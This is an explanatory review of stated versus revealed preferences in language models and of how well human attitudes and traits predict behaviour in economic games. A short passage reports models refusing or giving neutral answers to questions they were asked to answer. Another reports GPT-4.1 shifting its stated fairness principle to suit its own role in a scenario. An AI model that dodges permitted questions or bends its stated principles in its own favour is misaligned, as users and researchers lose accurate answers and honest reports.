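# Stated and revealed preferences in language models: do self-reported traits predict choices in economic games?

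## Stated preferences, revealed preferences and the games used to test them

Researchers can give a language model a psychological questionnaire that asks how strongly it agrees, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I feel close to other people". They can also have it play a game with a partner, in which defecting earns the model more points and the partner fewer. A model might answer 7 to the statement and then defect in a fresh conversation. Would knowing its answer help an observer understand the defection or predict what the model will do next time? Psychologists call the degree to which a score predicts separately observed behaviour its predictive validity.

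A stated preference is what a person or model reports about its values, intentions or character when asked, for example by rating itself on a scale. A revealed preference is what an observer infers about values from choices. If a model rates itself as cooperative and then defects once in a game, the defection does not prove the self-report false. The model may have expected its partner to defect, or may have treated the game as a textbook exercise with a known solution. To compare stated and revealed preferences, a researcher has to know what else could have produced the self-report and the choice.

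### Where the distinction comes from

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals that she prefers x to y. Under Samuelson's "weak axiom", she should not reveal on another occasion that she prefers y to x. Later economists extended the test to longer chains of choices and to the limited sets of choices that a researcher can observe. If the choices pass, some utility function (a numerical ranking of the options) fits them.

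The test checks only consistency, so someone who always keeps all the money passes it, as does someone who always shares equally. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model divided 100 points between itself and another agent in 25 rounds, with exchange rates that changed from round to round. On an index where 1 means full consistency with some utility function, the models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999, compared with averages of 0.860 to 0.967 in comparable experiments with people. These models' choices within one kind of task are therefore consistent enough for an observer to infer a preference from them. The index does not measure how generous that preference is or whether it holds in another game.

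*Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) describes stated preference methods as "just asking" and traces them to a paper that the psychologist Leon Thurstone presented to economists in 1931. Thurstone asked people how many pairs of shoes they would need with six hats to be as satisfied as they would be with eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. The economists in the audience doubted that such answers could predict what people buy, and the profession made little use of the method for about forty years.

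Market researchers revived the use of stated preferences. They first asked people to rate a product's features and rank them by importance, but the answers predicted demand poorly. From 1983 they described several products and asked people to pick one, as they would in a shop, and this format became widely accepted for forecasting sales. Ben-Akiva and his co-authors describe the underlying issue as congruence, meaning whether the question and the real choice require sufficiently similar thinking. By that standard, a general statement about feeling close to others is very different from a decision about sharing ten dollars with a stranger.

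Economists and AI researchers define revealed preferences differently. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, use the term "revealed preference data" only for choices in actual markets, and count choices between hypothetical options in a survey as stated preference data. By that definition, most games played by language models would yield stated preferences, since nobody pays the model. (Of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four wrote a hypothetical payment scheme into the prompt, six wrote none, and two did so for some tasks only.) Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, define a model's stated preference as the general principle it endorses in answer to an abstract question, and its revealed preference as the principle an observer infers from its decisions in concrete scenarios.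 Research on language models mostly follows this looser usage, as does the account below, so a choice in a game counts as revealed even when the points are worth nothing.

### Why neither one is automatically the true preference

A person can describe herself as generous without giving anything up, and doing so may improve her reputation. Psychologists call the tendency to give flattering answers social desirability. People also fail to carry out plans they stated sincerely. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites a company where two-thirds of the employees surveyed said their savings rate was too low. A third of these said they planned to raise it within two months, but almost none did.

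The same authors give strong reasons not to conclude that the behaviour shows what the employees really wanted. They report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. Changing the default is unlikely to have changed what employees wanted, so at least some of these choices reflect inertia. Complexity, inexperience and marketing also distort choices.

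Beliefs also distort the inference. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a person who, after seeing a coin land heads six times in a row, arranges to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she arranges the opposite. An observer who knows about the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, can conclude that she prefers blueberries, while one who takes the bets at face value, as a taste for betting on changes in coin flips, learns nothing about which fruit she prefers. The problem is worse in games, because a good move usually depends on what the other player will do. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, the philosopher Hausman (2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is so unclear that economists should abandon it, and he gives game theory as the most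 vivid illustration.

Framing affects models as well. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, and it said yes. They then described a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others and insisted on equal bonuses, and gave the model two explanations to choose from. It chose the colleague's wish for more money. When they changed only the role, so that the model was the one who had contributed less, it chose the other explanation, that performance is hard to measure.

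Few researchers have gone as far as Hausman. Beshears and colleagues hold that a good theory of decisions should explain what people say as well as what they do. They think self-reports can't be taken at face value, but carry some information about goals and can help predict later behaviour. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) also deny that revealed preference methods are automatically superior. So when a model's questionnaire answers don't match its choices in a game, either measurement may be faulty.

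### The basic games

An economic game is a task with fixed rules and payoffs in which a player's choices affect both that player and others. Six recur in the literature. The amounts below are small examples, and studies vary them.

In the **dictator game**, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Because the giver doesn't have to predict how the other player will respond, this game comes closest to directly measuring how much the giver cares about the other player's payoff. But a giver may also split the money evenly to follow a fairness norm or to look good to the experimenter.

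The **ultimatum game** adds a veto for the second player. The first player proposes how to divide the $10, and if the second rejects the offer, both get nothing. A proposer may offer $4 out of generosity or out of fear that the responder would reject $2. A responder who rejects $2 gives up that money to deprive the proposer of $8. This is usually interpreted as punishment for unfairness, though a spiteful responder would make the same choice.

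In the **trust game**, the sender starts with $10 and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver then decides how much to return. If the sender passes all $10, the receiver holds $30 and can return $15, which leaves both with $15, or return nothing. If the sender passes x and the receiver returns y, the sender ends with 10 − x + y and the receiver with 3x − y, so the sender comes out ahead only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum. A large transfer may be an investment by someone who expects a return or a gift by someone who expects none, and researchers cannot tell which from the amount alone. The receiver's decision is easier to interpret because it comes last and doesn't depend on a guess about what the other player will do.

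In the **prisoner's dilemma** and the **stag hunt**, two players choose at the same time. The first number in each pair in the table is a player's own payoff, and the second is the partner's.

| Own move | Partner's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (hunt stag) | Cooperate (hunt stag) | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Cooperate (hunt stag) | Defect (hunt hare) | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Defect (hunt hare) | Cooperate (hunt stag) | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
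| Defect (hunt hare) | Defect (hunt hare) | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But if both defect, they earn 1 each, less than the 3 each they would earn by both cooperating. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates, are called social dilemmas. Defection may reflect indifference to the partner or fear of being the only one to cooperate.

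An observer who sees one move can't work out how much a player cares about the partner's payoff without knowing what the player expects the partner to do. Suppose that a player values the partner's payoff at a fraction w of their own and expects the partner to cooperate with probability p. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation is then the better move only if w is at least (1 + p)/(4 − p). This threshold is 2/3 for a player certain that the partner will cooperate and 1/4 for one certain that the partner will defect. A player with w = 1/2 would therefore defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. (Many people do the reverse and cooperate when they expect cooperation, so a fixed weight is too simple a picture of them.) Repeated play adds another possible explanation for cooperation, since even a selfish player may cooperate today to keep the partner cooperating tomorrow.

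In the stag hunt, players have no temptation to desert a partner who hunts stag, because staying gives them 4 and deserting gives them 3, so the game isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense. Hunting hare is the safe choice, and a player who cares only about their own payoff should hunt stag only if they think the partner is at least 75% likely to do the same. Choosing hare therefore reflects a player's confidence in the partner more than the player's kindness.

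The **public goods game** extends the social dilemma to a group. Four players each have $10 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, so a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with $20, and if nobody contributes, each keeps $10. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with $25 and the others with $15 each. Players may contribute little because they are selfish, because they don't want to be the only one paying, or because they don't follow the arithmetic.

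### What a self-report from a language model is

A self-report scale is a list of statements about oneself, each with the same numbered answers, such as from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher reverses the scores for statements worded in the opposite direction to the trait being measured (such as "I feel distant from people"), then averages all the scores. When the respondent is a person, researchers assume that they consult their memories and habits, however imperfectly, before answering.

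To test a model, the researcher sends it the statement and the permitted answers as text. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. For example, a model that answers "6" three times out of four and "5" otherwise at T = 1 will answer "6" nine times out of ten at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability that it answers "6" approaches 1. Because each answer is one draw from a distribution, a careful study collects many. The default temperature in the tests by Wang and colleagues was 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, so using the defaults means comparing the two models at different temperatures.

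Developers and researchers can also start the conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. A persona prompt is one such instruction, which tells the model to answer or act as someone with given traits. Wang and colleagues found that assigned personas, such as an occupation, significantly changed the models' preferences but not the consistency of their choices. In about half of the study's behavioural games, switching from open answers to multiple choice also significantly changed the outputs of all four models. Researchers call the exact way of asking, including the answers allowed, the elicitation protocol. A statement that "the model scored 6 on trust" is incomplete unless the protocol is reported with it.

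A model does not ordinarily remember one conversation in the next. Some consumer products carry notes between chats, but in most experiments the model receives only the text that the researcher sends. A model that fills in a questionnaire in one session and plays a game in another therefore has no record of its questionnaire answers. If both tasks are in the same session, those answers become part of the prompt for the game. Gu and colleagues advise starting afresh for every prompt because a model shown its own earlier statement often tries to stay consistent with it. Separate sessions test whether the same disposition appears twice, while a shared session tests whether the model follows up on what it has just written. The latter may also be worth studying for researchers who want to know how a deployed assistant will behave in a long conversation.

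Training directly shapes how a model describes itself. After the first stage of training on text, developers adjust the model using examples and human ratings of good answers, including answers about itself. Some models refuse to answer questions about their preferences; Wang and colleagues quote replies stating that, as an AI, the model can't take part in surveys or make decisions. In the study by Gu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, on average across most categories, even though the prompts demanded one of two options. It did choose in concrete scenarios, but the study had to exclude it from the comparison because there were no stated preferences to set against those choices. A developer could equally train a model to describe itself as caring. Its score for that trait would then reflect the developer's decision, and wouldn't show whether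 the training also affected its choices in games.

A model's answers may also describe someone else's preferences rather than its own. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories and prompted it to choose as a human would. Its choices predicted those of an American respondent (a correlation of 0.33) better than another respondent's choices did (0.22). This shows that GPT-5.4 can describe people's preferences, as the researchers intended, but not what it would choose for itself in a game. The same ambiguity can go unnoticed. One of the "stated preference" questions in the study by Gu and colleagues asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching choice puts the model in the place of a man called Peter or a woman called Kate. The model's two answers could differ simply because the first question is about people in general and the second is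 about one character.

### Social connection and how psychologists measure it

Social connection is the reported sense of being close to, or belonging with, other people or a particular partner. Because it is a feeling, counting friends or phone calls does not measure it, and people with busy social lives can score low.

Psychologists have several scales for a general feeling of belonging. The Social Connectedness Scale, which Richard Lee and Steven Robbins published in 1995, consists largely of statements about feeling distant from other people and from society, so disagreeing with them indicates connection. The General Belongingness Scale, published in 2012, covers feeling accepted and included, and feeling left out. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures loneliness instead, and its third version has 20 questions about how often the respondent feels, for instance, a lack of companionship. The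 Need to Belong Scale measures how much someone wants acceptance, which a person can want badly without having.

In 1992 Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan published the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which measures how close a respondent feels to one named person. It is a single item with seven pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for the other person. The circles only touch in the first picture and almost coincide in the last, and the respondent picks the picture that best describes the relationship. A researcher using the scale with a text-only model has to describe the circles in words, and it isn't obvious that the item then still measures the same thing.

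Feeling connected to people in general is different from feeling close to a particular person. A lonely man may be very close to his sister, and a woman who feels at home everywhere may have no special tie to a stranger in an experiment. If general connection matters, it should affect how much people give to anonymous strangers in the dictator game. Closeness to a partner should matter in games with that partner. It could make a player care more about the partner's payoff or feel more confident that the partner will cooperate. That confidence can change even a selfish player's choice in the stag hunt, but not in the dictator game, where the partner makes no choice.

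The general scales are also harder to apply to models. A question about how often one lacks companionship presupposes a past, and a model in a fresh conversation has none apart from its training. Questions about closeness to a partner are easier to make specific, because the prompt can identify the partner as a stranger, the user, or another copy of the same model. But then the researcher has written the relationship into the prompt, and a high closeness score may reflect only what the prompt says.

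## How well people's attitudes predict what they do

Psychologists have compared what people say with what they do since the 1930s. Most of this research concerned attitudes, meaning how favourably someone regards a person, group, object or act. For decades, attitudes predicted behaviour so poorly in these studies that some psychologists wanted to abandon the concept. Later researchers showed the concept was useful by working out which questions can predict which acts.

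### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the establishments to ask whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

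The design of LaPiere's 1934 study can't show that attitudes don't guide behaviour, though many later writers treated it as proof that they don't. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) recounts Dillehay's 1973 objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. LaPiere also asked about a whole group in his letter, while the clerk saw two particular guests travelling with an American professor. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that psychologists have misread LaPiere, and that he had found a discrepancy between people's real tendency to act in a certain way and what an attitude questionnaire measures.

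Howerton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012. Bed and breakfast owners declined or ignored emails about a honeymoon booking more often when the sender was a man with a male partner than when he had a female partner. When the researchers telephoned other bed and breakfasts, every owner accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. But this study also compared different people in different situations.

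In 1937, Corey measured college students' attitudes towards cheating at the start of a semester, then let the same students mark their own tests. Their attitudes were almost uncorrelated with how much they cheated.

### The case against attitudes and traits

By the late 1960s, psychologists had published at least 45 studies that compared people's stated attitudes with their observed behaviour. They usually summarised the result as a correlation, which is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when one rises in exact proportion to the other. Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and concluded that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often "near zero". If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60% of people with above-average attitude scores also score above average on the behaviour, compared with 50% by chance. Wicker doubted that people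 have stable attitudes that influence both their words and their actions.

A year earlier, in *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel had made a similar case against broad personality traits. He argued that questionnaire scores for these traits seldom correlated above about 0.30 with behaviour in a particular situation. He also argued that psychologists had underestimated how much people's behaviour changes between situations; for example, someone who is honest about money may still cheat in an exam.

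Flattering answers from respondents could not account for the weak correlations between attitudes and behaviour. Psychologists tried to avoid such answers by using questionnaires that hid their purpose, and by measuring physical signs that people can't easily control, such as sweating and pupil width. Few studies checked whether these measures predicted behaviour better. In those that did, Ajzen and colleagues report, the undisguised questions predicted it better than the disguised ones.

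### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein proposed a different explanation in 1977. Any act involves an action, a target, a context and a time. For example, someone might enrol (the action) in a continuing education course (the target) at a local college (the context) the next time it runs (the time). Their principle of compatibility requires the question and the behaviour to match on all four and to be equally broad or narrow. To predict whether someone will enrol at any college in the next twelve months, a researcher should ask about enrolling at any college in that period, not about the value of education.

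Two older studies fit this explanation. Ostrom (1969) tried to predict church attendance, donations and time spent in meditation from people's general attitudes towards the church, and the median correlation was 0.19. Kothandapani (1971) asked about attitudes towards using birth control, and the median correlation with contraceptive use was 0.68. When Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed the literature, they found a correlation of 0.83 between how closely the attitude question matched the behaviour and how strongly attitude and behaviour were related. That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because they were testing their own idea on studies that differed in many other ways.

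Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (1995), provides a cleaner comparison, using eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude question matched the behaviour. Attitudes towards the specific act correlated with behaviour at 0.54, while general attitudes towards the object did so at only 0.13. In the terms used above, 68% of people with above-average scores on the specific question would also be above average on the behaviour, compared with 54% for the general question.

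Some of the highest correlations in this literature also come partly from relying on people's own reports of their behaviour. Manstead and colleagues (1983) asked pregnant women about their attitudes towards breastfeeding, then asked them in a second questionnaire, six weeks after the birth, how they had fed their babies. The correlation was 0.67. Studies of exercise and drug use often relied on self-reports too. Kraus, whose full analysis covered 88 studies, found higher correlations where researchers had measured behaviour by self-report. People who exaggerate both their enthusiasm for exercise and the amount they do will make their attitudes look more predictive than they are.

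### Averaging many acts

A researcher may still want to know whether a general attitude or trait has any bearing on behaviour. The answer depends on how many acts the researcher observes. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured attitudes towards religion and asked people which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. The attitudes usually predicted single behaviours poorly, but correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total. (This was another comparison of one self-report with another.)

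Seymour Epstein made a similar reply to Mischel in 1979. He measured people's feelings and behaviour repeatedly and showed that measurements from one day poorly predicted those from another, but averages over many days were much more stable. He also found that personality questionnaires could predict behaviour once he had sampled enough of it.

The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a questionnaire score correlates at r with each of k acts, and the acts correlate at c with one another. The score's correlation with the average of all the acts is then

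r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

With r = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the correlation is 0.20 for one act, 0.46 for the average of ten and 0.61 for the average of a hundred. Each act has its own accidental causes, such as a bad mood or a misunderstood instruction, and averaging largely cancels these out, leaving what the acts have in common.

The acts also have to represent the whole domain, as Ajzen and colleagues point out, so repeating one act a hundred times would not have the same effect. Someone who likes the church may give it money or time or organise a picnic, and a researcher who records only donations will miss most of this. Predicting the average well also doesn't make any single act easier to predict. A score that forecasts a partner's conduct over a year is little help in deciding whether to trust that partner with $10 this afternoon.

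### When attitudes predict best

Even with a good match, the correlation varies widely. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, tried to find out why by combining the results of many experiments. In these experiments, people met something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a proposed university exam, reported an attitude towards it and later had a chance to act. Studies that measured only intentions were excluded. Across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, the average correlation was 0.52. The table gives the averages for several of their comparisons.

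| Comparison | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards the act, or towards the object | 0.58 (act) | 0.44 (object) |
| Match in whether people reported the attitude and acted in public or in private | 0.54 (close match) | 0.37 (poor match) |
| Information about the object | 0.55 (one-sided) | 0.43 (two-sided) |
| Number of times people reported the attitude | 0.59 (repeatedly) | 0.48 (once) |

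Stable attitudes also predicted behaviour better. This helps explain the effect of one-sided information, since a person who has heard only good things about a product has less reason to change her mind before she reaches the shop. The effect of repeated reporting is a concern for study design, because expressing an attitude makes it easier to recall, so asking about it may strengthen the relation the researcher set out to measure.

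Almost all of these experiments took place in laboratories with college students, and in 44% of the conditions the researchers measured the behaviour immediately after the attitude. This setting favours a close match between the two, so the average in daily life is likely to be lower than 0.52.

Direct experience of the object has a less certain effect. In an experiment by Regan and Fazio (1977), people's reported interest in several kinds of puzzle correlated at 0.51 and 0.54 with two measures of what they later chose to play if they had tried the puzzles, and at 0.22 and 0.20 if they had only seen descriptions and already solved examples. But across all the experiments that Glasman and Albarracín combined, the average correlation was lower with direct experience (0.41) than without it (0.52). Experience improved prediction only after they controlled for other differences between the studies.

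Attitudes also predict behavior better when people have a personal stake in the issue. In 1982 Sivacek and Crano asked students their views on a proposed graduation exam and recorded whether they signed a petition against it, volunteered to help the campaign and pledged hours of work. Attitudes correlated with the single acts at 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and at 0.60 to 0.74 among the third whom it would affect most. In the most affected third, the correlation with all three acts combined was 0.82.

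Circumstances can weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, analysed 1,001 correlations and related them to how difficult each behaviour was and how much social pressure people felt to perform it. At average levels of both, attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.41. When both were one standard deviation above average, the correlation fell to 0.30. For example, a student's attitude to school has less influence on whether she finishes if everyone around her expects her to.

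### The Theory of Planned Behavior

Ajzen built the principle of compatibility into the Theory of Planned Behavior, which grew out of his earlier work with Fishbein. The theory starts from one specific act, such as returning at least half of the money to the sender in tomorrow's trust game.

The theory first considers the player's attitude towards that act, which depends on what she thinks will follow from it and how much she values each consequence. She may expect to please the sender and to go home with less money. Next comes the subjective norm, her sense of whether people who matter to her would approve. Perceived behavioural control is how far she believes that she can do it, which would be low if she thought that the rules might prevent her. These three together determine how strongly she intends to return the money:

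intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived control

Researchers estimate the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which differ between behaviours, from data. The intention then leads to the act if she has as much control as she thinks. General traits and values affect the act only through the beliefs they encourage at the start of this process. On this account, a person's warmth leads her to return the money only if it affects what she thinks about returning this money to this sender, which is one reason a broad trait would predict a single act weakly.

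*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of about 0.47 between intentions and behaviour, from meta-analyses of research on people. It reports that the correlation between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceeds 0.20. At correlations of 0.47 and 0.20, about 66% of people with above-average intentions would show above-average behaviour, compared with about 56% of people with above-average trait scores.

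With a correlation of 0.47, many intentions still go unfulfilled, like those of the employees who planned to raise their savings rate and almost never did. An intention can change before the occasion arrives, or the person may forget or meet an obstacle. Intentions also apply to a narrower range of behavior than traits do. The player's intention to return half the money in tomorrow's trust game is little help in predicting what she would do in a public goods game, so the researcher would need new questions for that game. A trait questionnaire is meant to cover both games, but it predicts behavior in each less well.

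### Why questionnaires and laboratory tasks disagree

Laboratory tasks may also measure behaviour poorly. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, collected findings on self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. In each field, questionnaires and tasks that supposedly measured the same thing had an average correlation between 0 and 0.20. For self-control, *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.10.

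Part of the explanation is low reliability, meaning that a measure gives different results when a researcher repeats it. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Many tasks have low reliability because psychologists designed them to demonstrate an effect that everyone shows to about the same degree. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour in which a word appears, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "green" appears in red. But if people barely differ, the task can't rank them. Dang and colleagues call this the reliability paradox, following Hedge and colleagues. An economic game in which almost everyone splits the money equally would have the same problem.

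Suppose the variance between people is 100 and the error variance is 150. The reliability is then 100/250, or 0.4. If the errors are independent, four times as many trials would cut the error variance to 37.5 and raise the reliability to 0.73.

Low reliability reduces the correlation that a researcher can observe. Random error doesn't make two measures vary together any more or less, but it spreads out the scores on each. Since a correlation is the shared variation divided by the spread of both measures, it shrinks:

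observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a task has a reliability of 0.4, and the traits they measure have a true correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.28. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.57. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 30 participants if the correlation is 0.5, but nearly 100 if it is 0.28. Raising the task's reliability to 0.73, as in the example above, would increase the observed correlation to 0.38.

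Unreliability can't fully explain the weak correlations, though. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of only 0.18. Dang and colleagues note that some reliable tasks still correlate weakly with questionnaires, and that correcting for unreliability doesn't always help. They think the two methods often measure different things. On a questionnaire, people judge how they usually behave across many situations, while a task measures how well they perform on one occasion when told to do their best. For example, people who score high on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism describe themselves as low in empathy but do no worse than others on reliable tests of it, apparently because they can work out what others feel but usually don't try to.

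That distinction between ability and habit applies less to economic games, where players choose what they want to do and there is no correct answer, but the contrast between one occasion and many still fully applies.

When questionnaires and behavioural tasks disagree, the task is often the weaker measure. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes research in which about 1,500 people's reports of how often they took real risks were more closely related to personality questionnaires than to risk-taking tasks. This comparison favours questionnaires, because the real risks were self-reported too. The evidence in *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* is less open to that objection. Among students at low-income French schools, a behavioural task predicted outcomes worse than questionnaires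 did, and the best predictor was a questionnaire teachers filled in about them.

A task that ranks people poorly may still track changes within one person. In a study that Dang and colleagues cite, people repeatedly took a short test of self-restraint in daily life. When someone did worse than usual, they snacked more in the following hour, but people who did worse overall did not snack more than others. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to use a self-report to predict which respondents will cooperate most or when a given respondent will cooperate more than usual, because evidence that it predicts one does not show that it predicts the other.

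### When to expect a self-report to predict behaviour

The research on people suggests that a self-report will predict behaviour best under these conditions:

- The respondent who answers the question is also the one who acts.
- The question specifies the same action, target, context and time as the behaviour. "I will return at least half of what this stranger sends me" is a better question for a trust game than "I am a trustworthy person".
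- If the question is general, the researcher averages behaviour over many varied occasions, such as several games with different partners.
- Respondents differ from one another on both measures, and each measure gives nearly the same result when the researcher repeats it.
- The attitude or intention stays the same between the question and the act. This is more likely when the respondent already has the information that will matter at the moment of choice, and it also helps if the respondent has a stake in the outcome.
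- The respondent is able to perform the act without great difficulty, feels little outside pressure, and is as visible to others when acting as when answering.

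## Self-reports and social connection as predictors of human play in economic games

Economic games meet some of these conditions better than many laboratory tasks. People differ widely in how much they give or contribute, and most make similar choices when they play again. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, cite test-retest reliabilities of about 0.70 to 0.80 for choices within a game, and correlations of about 0.40 between the same people's choices in different games. If a single disposition produced all of the correlation between games, a perfect measure of it would correlate at √0.40, or about 0.63, with play in any one game, which is far higher than the correlation for any questionnaire.

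### Why a trait shows in some games and not in others

Thielmann and colleagues combined 3,523 results from 770 studies relating 51 personality traits to prosocial behaviour, meaning choices that benefit others, often at a cost to oneself. The studies used the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the commons dilemma, in which players draw on a shared pool that regrows only if they leave something in it. After correction for unreliable measurement, the average correlations ranged from -0.18 to 0.26.

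The researchers argue that a trait can affect a choice only if the game lets people act on it. A dictator can keep all the money without fear of retaliation, so the dictator game leaves room for unconditional concern for others. A responder in the ultimatum game can't gain at the proposer's expense but can reward or punish the proposer, so forgiving and vengeful people have reason to act differently. In games with several rounds, players choose between an immediate gain and a longer-term one, so self-control should matter. When players must choose before they know what their partner will do, their beliefs about other people should also matter.

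A game's payoffs also limit which motives can affect players' choices. In the usual trust game, both players start with the same amount, so a sender who dislikes inequality can't reduce it by sending money. Dislike of inequality correlated at 0.22 with giving in the dictator game but at only 0.08 with sending in the trust game.

The table gives the average correlations for five measures. Agreeableness, roughly warmth and cooperativeness, is one of the "Big Five" traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. Honesty-humility, from a rival six-trait model, is the tendency to treat people fairly even when one could safely exploit them.

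| Measure | Dictator: giving | Ultimatum: offering | Ultimatum: accepting | Trust: sending | Trust: returning | Social dilemmas: cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 0.32 | 0.24 | -0.03 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Altruism | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
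| Trust in people generally | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Honesty-humility fits the theory closely. It predicts what people do when they can exploit a partner but barely predicts whether they accept an ultimatum offer. The type of game accounted for 71% of the variation in its correlations with behavior. Across all games, 30 of the 33 traits that the theory links to a feature of the games had average correlations of at least 0.05 in absolute value, compared with 5 of the other 18.

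The theory was less accurate about reciprocity. Under the theory, forgiveness and the tendency to return favours should have predicted choices best in roles where a player reacts to the partner's move, but they didn't. Self-control and conscientiousness predicted almost nothing across the games. Trust also fits the theory poorly. A dictator has no need to trust anyone, yet people who report more trust give more in the dictator game. That correlation (0.13) is almost as high as the one between reported trust and sending money in the trust game (0.16).

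Social value orientation, the weight someone puts on another's payoff relative to their own, has the highest average correlation with play across all games, at 0.26. Researchers measure it by having people choose between hypothetical allocations, such as 85 points each or 100 for oneself and 50 for a stranger, rather than by asking them to describe themselves. Thielmann and colleagues warn that the correlation is probably high partly because these choices resemble the games. On the definitions used here, social value orientation is a revealed preference, and its correlation with play mostly shows that people's choices in one task predict their choices in similar tasks.

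Among ordinary self-reports, proneness to guilt (correlation 0.22) and honesty-humility (0.20) best predict people's choices in economic games. If questionnaire scores correlated at 0.20 with choices across a group of language models, they would therefore predict those choices as well as one of the best trait scales does for people.

Smaller studies can suggest that different traits matter. A meta-analysis by Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), also called *Personality and prosocial behavior*, pooled 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations. It found that agreeableness and openness were associated with prosocial behaviour, while the other Big Five traits were not. In Thielmann and colleagues' much larger collection, openness and the other traits that they saw no reason to expect would affect play all had correlations at or near zero.

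### Whether the money has to be real

Language models play for points they can't spend, so it matters whether a human player's self-report predicts hypothetical choices as well as paid ones. Lönnqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz (2011), in *It pays to pay*, had 60 people play a prisoner's dilemma for money and another 60 play it hypothetically. Players were less generous when the money was real. Personality predicted their choices only in the paid game, where people low in neuroticism and high in openness cooperated more. Attitudes to risk mediated the effect of neuroticism. Neuroticism may have mattered only in the paid game because anxious players fear being the only one to cooperate, and they have little to fear when no money is at stake.

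With 60 people in a group, a correlation between a personality trait and choices has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. If the correlation were zero in one group, it would have to be about 0.35 in the other for the difference between the groups to be significant. A trait's correlation with choices can easily be significant in one group but not in the other, even when its true effect is the same in both.

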